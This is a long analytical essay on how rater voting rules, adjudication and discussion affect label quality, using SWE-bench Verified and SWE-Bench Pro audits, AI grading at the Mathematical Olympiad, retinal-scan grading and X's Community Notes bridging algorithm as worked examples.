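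The developer can then clarify the instructions and ask new raters about the items that caused stable disagreement. If the new panel agrees, the original wording probably caused the disagreement. If it splits as before, the raters may hold different values or different beliefs about the facts, such as whether it is safe to recommend tea for a cough. Evidence can settle a factual dispute but not a dispute over values. When the dispute is over values, the developer can keep the vote shares, as with split votes in preference data, or require support from raters who usually disagree, as Community Notes does.

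Using more than two labels can also make the choice of threshold matter less. He et al. gave raters a shared set of 15 written rules and four labels: allow, warn, review (check a missing fact first) and refuse. Two raters chose the same label for 85.5% of 27,819 items before any adjudication. Pairs of raters in DelegationBench, who also had four options, agreed 66% of the time, but the tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the written rules.

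A "warn" label lets a developer act on a single objection without blocking the answer. If one evaluator objects to a chatbot suggesting tea for a cough, the chatbot could still suggest it and add that a cough lasting for weeks needs a doctor. The developer could require several objections before the chatbot refuses to answer.

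## SWE-bench Verified: one objection out of three removes a task

Evaluators' objections can also decide which tasks belong in a benchmark. SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether AI agents can fix software. Its tasks are problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers have since fixed. An agent gets the project's code and the text of the report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It never sees the tests used to grade its work, which come from the project and include those written for the original fix.

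OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used SWE-bench to help judge how well its models could act autonomously, one of the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. If a task's tests reject correct solutions, capable models fail it and the company underestimates them. In one task, a user reports that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores one of its settings. A solution passes only if it issues a warning with the exact wording the project's programmers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

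### The 2024 screen

OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Ratings ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant a serious problem. Raters could also flag any other major fault.

OpenAI used the most severe of each task's three ratings, so one serious flag removed a task. Keeping a task therefore required unanimity. At least one rater flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%, and the screen removed 68.3% of tasks overall. OpenAI called the process "likely to be overzealous" but wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained.

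GPT-4o's results suggest that the screening was too strict. The model's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the screened version. These scores imply that it solved about 8% of the removed tasks, so at least those were not impossible.

Wrongly removing a task did OpenAI little harm, because about 539 tasks survived and it needed only 500. But the screen removed a much larger share of long tasks than of shorter ones. Raters estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer an hour or more. OpenAI included as many of the surviving long tasks as it could and ended up with 45, or about 12% of the long tasks, while about 37% of the shorter ones survived. Long tasks may have more real flaws, since a bigger fix has more details that a test can require. They are also the most useful for measuring autonomy, so a developer might have done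 better to send flagged long tasks to adjudication instead of deleting them.

### What a majority rule would have kept

OpenAI released the individual ratings. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), all three raters agreed about the description in 1,110 tasks and split in 589. They agreed about the tests in 981 tasks and split in 718. All three found a serious problem with the description in only 61 tasks and with the tests in only 321.

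These counts don't show how many of the split votes had two flags, but we can estimate it from a measure of agreement. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) for the same ratings. With three raters per task, it is approximately

$$\alpha=1-\frac{s}{3f(1-f)}$$

where s is the share of tasks with a split vote and f is the share of all votes that were flags. For the tests, alpha was 0.41 and s was 42%, so f was about 39%. That makes roughly 2,010 flags, of which 963 came from the unanimous votes. The rest fit into 718 split votes only if about 330 had two flags and 390 had one. The same method works for the descriptions, although Oliva and colleagues give alpha as 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another.

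| Flags needed to remove a task | Removed for its tests | Removed for its description | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (OpenAI's rule) | 61% | 38% | 32% |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | about 38% | about 13% | roughly 50–65% |
| 3 of 3 | 19% | 4% | 78–81% |

Majority rule would therefore have kept somewhere between 850 and 1,100 tasks instead of 539. The range is wide because some tasks failed on both questions and because the published alphas are rounded. (The last two rows also leave out the other major faults that raters could flag.)

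If we assume that each task's tests are either fair or unfair and that raters err independently, we can estimate from the votes that about 40% of tasks had unfair tests, and that each rater flagged 77% of the unfair ones and 14% of the fair ones. By these estimates, OpenAI's rule removed about 360 tasks with fair tests, and roughly four in five of the tasks flagged by only one rater had fair tests. Majority rule would have kept the tasks with only one flag, but about 8% of all the tasks it kept would have had unfair tests. Under OpenAI's rule the share is about 1%, or about six of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

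### The 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently. If even one of them flagged a problem, another team checked whether it was real.

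The audit found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one task in the pylint project fail unless the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. In another 26, the tests were too broad and checked for behavior that the description did not include. One task in the sympy project describes a single problem but tests for three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

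All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 screen, so they made up at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks. The figure could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, and a model can pass an unfair test if it memorized the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning identified the software version that had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

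The 59.4% rate of flawed tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason strong models fail. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models read the description and tests of every task, and counted the tests as unfair if both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable correct solution. This method flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those agents had solved. It flagged 23% of all 500 tasks.

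The 23% is probably the best available estimate for the whole set. On a separate group of tasks with known answers, the two judges flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones, and correcting for those errors changes the estimate very little. But those tasks were clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier put the error rate for the whole set much lower, at 5–10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid.

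Unfair tests also made agents look less capable than they were, which is what OpenAI had wanted to prevent. Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests in flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 solutions that had failed then passed. Counting these as correct would raise the top 30 agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, but this is an upper bound because looser tests also let some wrong solutions through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed.

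### Why three raters missed the flaws

If raters had erred independently, we would expect SWE-bench Verified to contain about six tasks with unfair tests, or perhaps a dozen allowing for rounding in the published alpha. The audit found 75 with tests that were too narrow or too wide. All three raters must therefore have missed some flaws for a common reason, and correlated errors of this kind weaken any unanimity rule.

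All three raters sometimes missed the same fault. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* rechecked the tasks whose tests all three had passed and removed 148 of them (22%), mostly because the tests required an exact error message that the description didn't give. The raters had flagged this fault in other tasks, so at least some of them knew to look for it.

The team found the same problem in Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in seven other programming languages. According to *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), its 68 raters followed OpenAI's guidelines but worked in pairs, reviewing each other's ratings and agreeing on a final label. They kept 66% of the tasks, about twice OpenAI's share. The recheck removed 384 tasks (23%) whose tests both raters had approved, almost the same proportion as with three raters. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But if raters had overlooked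 these messages independently, a third rater should have caught many of them. It seems more likely that the guidelines didn't draw enough attention to the problem, or that an exact message looks reasonable to anyone who has just read the original fix.

The rating scale may have contributed too. As Oliva and colleagues describe it, a 1 meant the tests might miss some unusual solutions, and a 2 meant they missed several reasonable ones. A rater could notice a flaw, decide it affected only unusual solutions, and give the task a 1, which kept it in the benchmark. The scale is hard to apply. Seven researchers on the SPICE project used it to rate 840 tasks from another dataset, after a week of practice and with weekly meetings to discuss disagreements. Their alpha never reached 0.67, the minimum they considered reliable.

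But a vague scale explains the split votes better than the missed flaws. If raters had placed the line between 1 and 2 at random, one of the three would often have given a flawed task a 2, and OpenAI's rule would have removed it. For a vague scale to explain a missed flaw, it had to make all three raters score the task too low, perhaps because they dismissed a valid solution as unusual.

The 2026 engineers also had evidence that the first raters lacked. In August 2024 the best agents solved only 20% of the original SWE-bench, so reviewers could learn almost nothing about a task from one more failure. By 2026 they could use a strong model's repeated failures to decide which tasks to examine. The model's attempts also included correct solutions that the tests had rejected, whereas the 2024 raters had to imagine such solutions. Subjects in the jury experiments had similar difficulty with events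 they had to imagine.

Still, most of the flaws were probably visible without looking at failed model attempts. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges flagged 117 tasks after seeing only the description and the tests, which the 2024 raters also had. The judges had instructions to list everything the tests required, mark what the description left open, and describe a correct solution that would fail. These instructions may have helped, but in a trial, judges caught 72% of known unfair tasks with a one-paragraph prompt, against 81% with the full instructions. The judges' ability and thoroughness may have mattered more than the method.

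A later review of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, gives a rough idea of how many more flawed tasks reviewers find by examining failed attempts. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) first had an AI agent compare each task's description with its tests and original fix, and a person review the results. This flagged 161 tasks. They then examined failed attempts by four combinations of models and tools, and flagged 39 more. About a fifth of the 200 flagged tasks were found only because a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

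### What more votes could have fixed

More raters would have caught more of the flaws that a careful reader might notice, but under a one-objection rule they would also have removed many more sound tasks. Suppose three more raters had checked the 500 tasks, and each had a 20% chance of spotting any given one of the 82 known flaws and a 14% chance of wrongly flagging any given sound task. The table treats the other 418 tasks as sound.

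| Screening of the 500 tasks | Flawed tasks left | Sound tasks left | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further screening | 82 | 418 | 16% |
| Three more raters, one flag removes a task | 42 | 266 | 14% |
| Three more raters, second team confirms each flag | 42 | 418 | 9% |

The extra raters would find about half of the flaws, but unless a second team confirmed their flags, the benchmark would lose more than a third of its sound tasks and end up barely cleaner. The last row optimistically assumes that the second team makes no mistakes. Even so, checking flags, the procedure OpenAI adopted in 2026, is likely to improve the benchmark more than adding votes would.

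Extra votes would help less with the exact error messages, because raters with the same guidelines would probably keep overlooking them. Adding a sentence to the guidelines might have prevented many of those mistakes with little effort. Votes and guidelines are not enough to catch flaws that nobody notices until a correct solution fails, so the developer also needs new solutions to try, from people or AI agents.

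We don't know exactly how the 82 tasks divide between these cases, because OpenAI hasn't published how many of the six engineers flagged each one. OpenAI could find out by giving new raters the tasks and the 2024 questionnaire, without telling them about model failures. If most of the new raters flagged a task, a few more votes would probably have caught it in 2024, but if hardly any did, the model's failures were needed to catch it.

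Tests can also be too weak, and neither the screen nor the audit was well suited to finding this problem. The 2024 questionnaire included a question about tests that reject valid solutions, but raters could report tests that accept wrong ones only under "other". An audit of tasks that a model fails won't find weak tests either, because weak tests make tasks easier to pass. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study, SWE-ABS, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 agents' solutions that had passed the original tests.

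### Five engineers and SWE-Bench Pro

After the 2026 audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task, and OpenAI counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions ask for a single space but the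 hidden test expects two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the five engineers had to call a task broken for it to count, only that disagreements went to further review. It reports that "not broken" was never the most common label for a flagged task. If this applies to all 286 tasks, going by the most common label would have put the broken share at 39%, so the company must have used a stricter standard to count only 249 as broken. The engineers looked only at tasks the filter flagged, and any broken tasks it missed would add to the total.

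The engineers and the AI-assisted review differed most over tests that were too weak. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%, a difference of about 39 tasks. They differed possibly because the AI-assisted review relied more on failed attempts, and a weak test rarely causes a failure. If so, a developer needs people to read the tests even when it has plenty of model failures to study.

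Dan and colleagues' revision of SWE-Bench Pro shows that adjudication can save flagged tasks. A rule that removed every flagged task would have deleted all 200, but their engineers checked each flag and found that it didn't hold in 45 tasks. When the description was at fault, they usually rewrote it and kept the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, then wrote a solution from the new description alone, and the team accepted the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The 2024 raters had to guess whether a competent programmer could pass, whereas this check tested it directly, though with only one attempt. The team discarded 89 tasks and kept 642, each of which at least one leading AI agent has solved.

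## Grading by discussion until all agree: Olympiad proofs and eye scans

A developer can ask raters to discuss split votes until they all agree, instead of discarding those votes. The resulting verdict can be weaker evidence than a unanimous independent vote. In the earlier example of five independent raters, a 5–0 approval multiplied the odds that an answer is good by 1,024. If the same raters discuss every item and the minority always gives in, a unanimous approval multiplies the odds by only about 16. Discussion improves on a majority vote only if raters change their minds for good reasons.

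### Who graded the Olympiad proofs

In the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, contestants write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had earned full marks on five problems, for 35 points. That was the minimum for a gold medal, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, so either model would have missed gold if it had lost one more point.

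OpenAI chose its own graders. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the company's Alexander Wei, who wrote that three former medallists graded each proof independently and that scores became final after "unanimous consensus". Wei's announcement gives only the final scores, so readers can't tell whether the graders agreed before they discussed the proofs or only afterwards. Agreement before discussion would be strong evidence for a score, but if one grader first wanted to deduct a point, the value of the consensus depends on why that grader gave way.

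Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the contest's own graders, called coordinators, marked DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria they used for students. The contest normally settles marks by discussion too. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a coordinator who blogs as vEnhance (2025) explains that the coordinators first agree on a marking scheme, which sets the points for partial progress. They and the student's team leader read the script before meeting to agree on a score. The leader argues for the student, while the coordinators try to keep marks consistent between countries. If they can't agree, the dispute can go to a meeting of the contest's jury.

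The main objection to OpenAI's procedure was that its graders didn't have this marking scheme, which is confidential. Joseph Myers, who had helped to grade DeepMind's 2024 entry, raised the issue in an online discussion before the contest (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He argued that a fair comparison with students requires the same scheme, so developers should arrange for coordinators to mark their proofs. *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) reports a similar complaint from Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's rival entry. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the organisers had offered the company only a version of the contest in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

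Some of the contest's graders were also sceptical of official-sounding claims. One wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of "officially graded" solutions were misrepresentations at best, because asking a couple of graders is not the same as using channels the contest endorses. Another wrote in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Neither grader names a company. DeepMind's claim had stronger support, since its announcement quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. But according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar also said that the organisation couldn't validate the methods behind AI entries, including whether people had helped.

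Both companies published their proofs, which is the best reply to doubts about the marks. A commenter on the coordinator's post read both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 had a long stretch that made no progress. Once a proof is public, any mathematician can look for a gap and others can check whether it is real. One sound objection then outweighs any number of approvals, without giving a careless objector a veto.

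Even when a proof is published, a reader who finds a small gap needs the marking scheme to know how many points to deduct, and the schemes can be harsh. For Problem 3 in 2025, vEnhance several times had to call over the coordinator in charge to assure a team leader that the scheme really was that strict. A published proof also doesn't show how many attempts the model made or who selected the one to submit.

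In 2026 the organisers graded AI entries themselves, so AI entries and students had the same graders, as Myers had wanted. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu, whose model was one of two to score 42 out of 42, said the rules prohibited any human intervention. How a panel divides partial credit also matters less when a proof is complete, and the model that Chen (2026) describes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* solved all six problems.

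### The same specialists before and after discussion

Nobody published the Olympiad graders' first marks, so we can't tell what discussion changed. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) does show this for eye scans. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced stage. They then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they all agreed. Krause and colleagues could therefore compare the specialists' majority vote with their verdict after discussion on the same 1,813 images.

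The table shows how often each method missed moderate or worse disease, taking the verdict reached by discussion as correct. It also includes three general ophthalmologists who graded the images separately.

| Method | Cases missed (of 210) | False alarms (of about 1,600) |
|---|---|---|
| One retina specialist, on average | about 48 | about 12 |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 25 | 10 |
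| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 34 | 31 |
| Majority of all six | 32 | 8 |

A majority vote of the three specialists missed half as many cases as a single specialist did, but it still missed 12% of them. Adding the votes of three more doctors increased the misses, although the comparison favours the specialists because their own discussion set the standard.

The majority had graded 22 of the 25 missed cases as free of disease. Only images with some disagreement went to discussion, so in each of those 22, exactly one of the three specialists had seen signs of disease. The same was true of another 58 images that the panel finally graded as mild. In total, a lone specialist persuaded the other two that disease was present on 80 of the 335 images with any disease. The panel changed its grade from disease to no disease on only nine images.

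A specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the verdict reached by discussion, and attributed 36% of the differences to missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease. A grader working alone can miss either one but recognise it at once when a colleague points it out.

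Through discussion, the specialists also discovered that they were using different rules. When grading swelling near the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (one disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head), while the protocol set the limit at one. A majority vote would have applied whichever rule two of the three used, and nobody would have noticed. The specialists corrected the inconsistency and reassessed the affected images.

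### How far to trust the discussed verdict

Krause and colleagues' comparison can't reveal mistakes in the discussed verdict, because it uses that verdict as the answer key. If all three specialists overlooked the same lesion, the image never reached discussion and counts as correctly graded. If the specialists erred independently, we would expect a majority vote to miss 13% of cases, given their individual error rates, and it actually missed 12%. Their errors therefore look independent, but perhaps only because the comparison can't detect the errors they shared. A Thai screening study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, has a similar limitation, because the researchers accepted the grade that the algorithm and the human grader agreed on if the image had not gone to adjudication.

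A lower threshold might have found many of the same cases without a meeting. If one specialist's grade of moderate or worse had been enough to count an image as diseased, the published error rates imply at most about 27 false alarms, compared with 10 under majority rule. If the specialists erred independently, all three would miss only two or three of the 210 cases. The real number could be higher, because the specialist who saw something may have graded it as mild. For a screening clinic that can examine flagged patients again, this rule could be cheaper than discussion.

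Later evidence supports the finding that specialists working alone miss diabetic eye disease, but the pattern doesn't extend to every disease. In *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, five specialists independently graded 300 photographs, and the researchers compared their grades with a final expert consensus. The specialists missed diabetic disease in 45 of 225 gradings where it was present and raised false alarms in 6 of the other 1,275. For damage to the optic nerve, they had only 14 misses in 230 gradings but 94 false alarms in 1,270. These are individual grades, so a majority vote would have prevented some of the errors. Still, they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume discussion will always make verdicts stricter.

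### What the discussed grades did for the model

Krause and colleagues used discussed grades to tune and test an AI model that detects the disease, but not to train it. The tuning set had 3,737 images, 0.22% as many as the training set. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. We can't credit the whole gain to discussion, because the team also used more training images, a higher image resolution and a newer architecture.

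The discussed grades did help the team recognise which changes worked. In detecting mild or worse disease, raising the image resolution appeared to improve AUC by only about 1% when the majority vote was the answer key, but AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when the discussed verdict was the key. At the old resolution, a microaneurysm could take up less than one pixel. Finding one that two of the specialists had overlooked counted as an error under the majority labels, which would hide much of the benefit of sharper images.

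For moderate or worse disease, the higher resolution alone improved AUC slightly more when measured against majority labels (by 0.026) than against discussed labels (by 0.018). Discussed labels therefore seem most valuable when the test depends on faint signs that a majority tends to miss. A developer can get this benefit by adjudicating only a small test set, not the training data.

### Persuasion and giving in

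Discussion can do much better or much worse than voting. The three specialists individually missed 25%, 26% and 18% of moderate or worse cases, and a majority vote missed 12%. If they erred independently and anyone who noticed the disease could always convince the others, the panel would miss about 1% after discussion. If two of them always deferred to the third, the panel would miss every case the third missed, which is at least 18%.

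Discussion is likely to improve the result when one rater has seen a decisive detail and can show it to the others, such as a lesion, a gap in a proof or an invented quotation. Wei told Scientific American that people reach consensus more easily on proofs than on poetry. Raters who discuss a poem may still agree, but this could be because the others gave in to whoever argued longest.

Grading without discussion keeps raters independent, but a rater who notices a detail that most others miss cannot point it out and will be outvoted. *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model* describes one such procedure, which sent each retinal image to one ophthalmologist after another until three grades matched. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of five ophthalmologists. If each ophthalmologist independently misses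 a quarter of cases, the procedure misses about 10% of them and needs 3.8 readings per image on average.

The jury experiments described earlier support both sides. Discussion helped Goeree and Yariv's subjects, who had little reason to defer to anyone. But Davenport and Winet's decisive voters changed their opinion of the target as well as their votes. This makes pressure on a last dissenter hard to detect, because someone who gives in to end a deadlock may sincerely say they were persuaded.

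Fatigue probably adds to the pressure to agree. The session can usually end once the dissenter gives way, so a long one favours stubborn raters over well-informed ones. Seniority can also distort the result, since a confident senior specialist who mistakes dust for a microaneurysm could convince two colleagues who had graded the image correctly.

Krause and colleagues' results don't rule this out. Discussion raised the majority's grade on 97 images and lowered it on 16. The specialists may have missed real signs of disease more often than they saw signs that weren't there, which is plausible given how often they missed microaneurysms. But a doctor may also find it harder to dismiss a colleague's warning than to accept it. The same doubt applies to the near-total agreement OpenAI's researchers reached after discussing summaries.

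Discussion also doesn't help when everyone overlooks the same problems, which is probably why the paired reviewers of Multi-SWE-bench passed so many flawed tasks.

### Writing down votes first

A developer can keep most of the benefits of both methods by having raters privately record a verdict and a reason before anyone speaks. Those votes are independent, so the developer can still use them to measure error correlation or to train on vote shares. The jury experiments also held straw polls before any binding vote, but everyone saw the results. Private votes put less pressure on the minority.

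Berger and colleagues' results on AI advice suggest that committing to an answer may also help people defend it. We can't be sure this holds when they disagree with a colleague, who can argue back.

Comparing the first votes with the final verdicts also shows what the discussion changed. If one rater's view nearly always prevails, the developer can check that person's record on items with known answers. If most changes follow a specific reason, such as a lesion that one rater marked on the image, persuasion is the more likely explanation. If hardly any verdicts change, the developer can skip the meetings and use the majority vote.

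A second panel provides a stronger test. Krause and colleagues recommend comparing different adjudication groups, and a developer could do this by giving two panels the same items without showing either the other's verdicts. If each panel is unanimous but the two often disagree, their unanimity came from the discussion rather than the evidence. The items should include some on which the first panel agreed from the start, because those were never discussed and may contain mistakes that everyone made.

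## Community Notes: from a share of votes to agreement across viewpoints

Discussion can pressure raters into giving way, but if they only vote, a large like-minded group can outvote everyone else. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, addresses this voting problem with a bridging rule, which requires approval from raters who usually disagree with one another. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if its ratings reach a published threshold.

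AI systems have been writing notes too since September 2025. By June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached the threshold, X's team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). People still do all the rating, so thousands of volunteers now judge AI-written notes under a rule that anyone can inspect. Researchers have also proposed using their ratings as a reward for training AI.

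### The old rule and the new one

Until 28 February 2022, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, and as unhelpful if at most 29% were. Any other note kept the default status, "Needs More Ratings", and stayed hidden. This was a strict supermajority rule, although X called it majority rule. A note with only five ratings needed all five to be positive.

The weakness was that raters choose which notes to rate. If a note pleases one political camp and most of its raters come from that camp, it can easily pass 84%.

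The new rule tries to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. It codes a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

- μ is the general tendency of ratings to be positive.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a line, and f_n is the note's slant on the same line. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.
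- i_n is the approval that remains once generosity and shared viewpoint have been accounted for. This is the note's score, and it must reach 0.40.

The algorithm estimates all these values from past ratings, not from raters' stated politics, so people who have rated many notes alike end up close together. In practice, the dimension that separates them mostly runs from left to right. X uses only one dimension "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), and expects to add more as the data grow. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about adding dimensions. They might capture differences in humour or writing style, and a note could then pass by bridging those differences.

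### A worked example

To find a note's score and slant, the algorithm minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values. X's penalty weights are 0.15 for the score and 0.03 for the slant, and it multiplies both by the average number of ratings per note. That average was about 69 in the January 2025 data, so for a single note the quantity to minimise is roughly

$$\sum_u (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+10\,i_n^2+2f_n^2$$

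Suppose μ and every rater's generosity are both 0.17, the average values that Selvam and colleagues use, and every rater sits at either +0.5 or −0.5 on the line. (The real algorithm estimates the raters' values at the same time.) The table compares four notes.

| Who rated the note | Helpful ratings | Old rule | Score i_n | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on one side, all approving | 100% | Shown | 0.29 | Hidden |
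| 170 on one side approving, 30 on the other objecting | 85% | Shown | 0.17 | Hidden |
| 10 on each side, all approving | 100% | Shown | 0.44 | Shown |
| 100 on each side: all of one approve, 60 of the other | 80% | Hidden | 0.44 | Shown |

The calculation is like fitting a line to points on a graph, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's slant, and its height in the middle, minus the 0.34 for general positivity and generosity, is the score. When all 200 raters are at +0.5, a high flat line fits their ratings as well as a steep one that is lower in the middle. The penalty on height is five times the penalty on slope, so the algorithm chooses the steep line and attributes much of the approval to shared viewpoint. The score stays below 0.30 no matter how many more people on that side approve.

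With ten raters on each side, a steep line would fit badly, so the approval has to go into the score. The fourth note shows that the new rule isn't always stricter. It would have failed at 84%, but it passes now because a majority on each side approves. If all 100 raters on one side approve, the note needs only 52 from the other. But 49 objections on one side are enough to hide it, so each side nearly has a collective veto.

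The basic rule also hides any note whose slant is 0.5 or more in either direction (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). The first two notes in the table would also fail that test.

The penalty also works against notes with few ratings. If five average raters on each side all approve, the score is only 0.33, and it takes 16 such raters to pass 0.40. Ten can be enough if they are stricter than average, because approval from someone who rarely gives it counts for more.

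### What happened after the change

The 2022 switch offers a rare chance to see how a new threshold affects the people voting under it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes in English.

The bridging rule gave a verdict on a smaller share of notes than the old rule, although that share grew over time. Raters' estimated viewpoints also became less sharply divided into two camps. To check this without relying on the algorithm's own estimates, Bertani and colleagues mapped who approved of whose notes. They scored how neatly people split into two camps that liked their own side's notes and rejected the other's, where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is a perfect split. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.65. At the same time, negative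 relationships rose from 32% to 39% of the total, so people objected more often even though their objections followed party lines less predictably.

A banner had told raters that one-sided support would no longer be enough, which could have encouraged them to judge notes differently. The number of raters in the raw data also rose from 6,155 to 12,813, and the newcomers may have been less partisan. But newcomers are unlikely to explain all of the change, because both shifts in partisanship remained when Bertani and colleagues looked only at people who rated in both periods. The researchers still can't rule out the effects of other changes on the platform or in the news.

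Bertani and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have raised the extra objections to earn the right to write notes, which they gain when their ratings match the final verdict. Pointing to an obvious flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support it. If this explanation is right, rewarding agreement pushes volunteers towards the easier verdict.

It is less clear whether notes got better. Bertani and colleagues had ten outsiders judge each of 160 notes, half from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The notes were sampled regardless of whether they had passed, so even a significant difference would have shown a change in what people wrote, not which rule chooses better notes. A more direct test would apply both rules to the same ratings and ask outsiders to judge the notes that only one rule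 passes.

### Why most notes stay hidden

Selvam and colleagues counted every rating and note up to January 2025:

| Ratings (126.9 million) | | Notes (1.85 million) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 59.7% | Shown as helpful | 7.9% |
| Somewhat helpful | 3.1% | Needs more ratings | 88.1% |
| Not helpful | 37.2% | Rated not helpful | 4.0% |

Most ratings are favourable, yet nearly nine notes in ten stay at the default outcome. One half of the table counts ratings and the other counts notes, and a popular note may collect hundreds of ratings while an obscure one gets none. But even a note with the average mix of ratings from a large, balanced audience would score only about 0.27.

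Disagreement is only part of the reason notes stay hidden. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes still waiting in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is in effect the minimum for showing a note. The share of notes waiting has stayed at about 88% for three years, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. So roughly 48% of all notes are hidden because too few people have rated them, and 40% because ten or more people rated them without producing a verdict. More raters might get notes in the first group shown, but would only confirm the split over many in the second.

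Waiting does harm here because the misleading post stays uncorrected while its note is hidden. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, while reposts have a half-life of about six hours. If reposting keeps slowing at that rate, about 95% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears.

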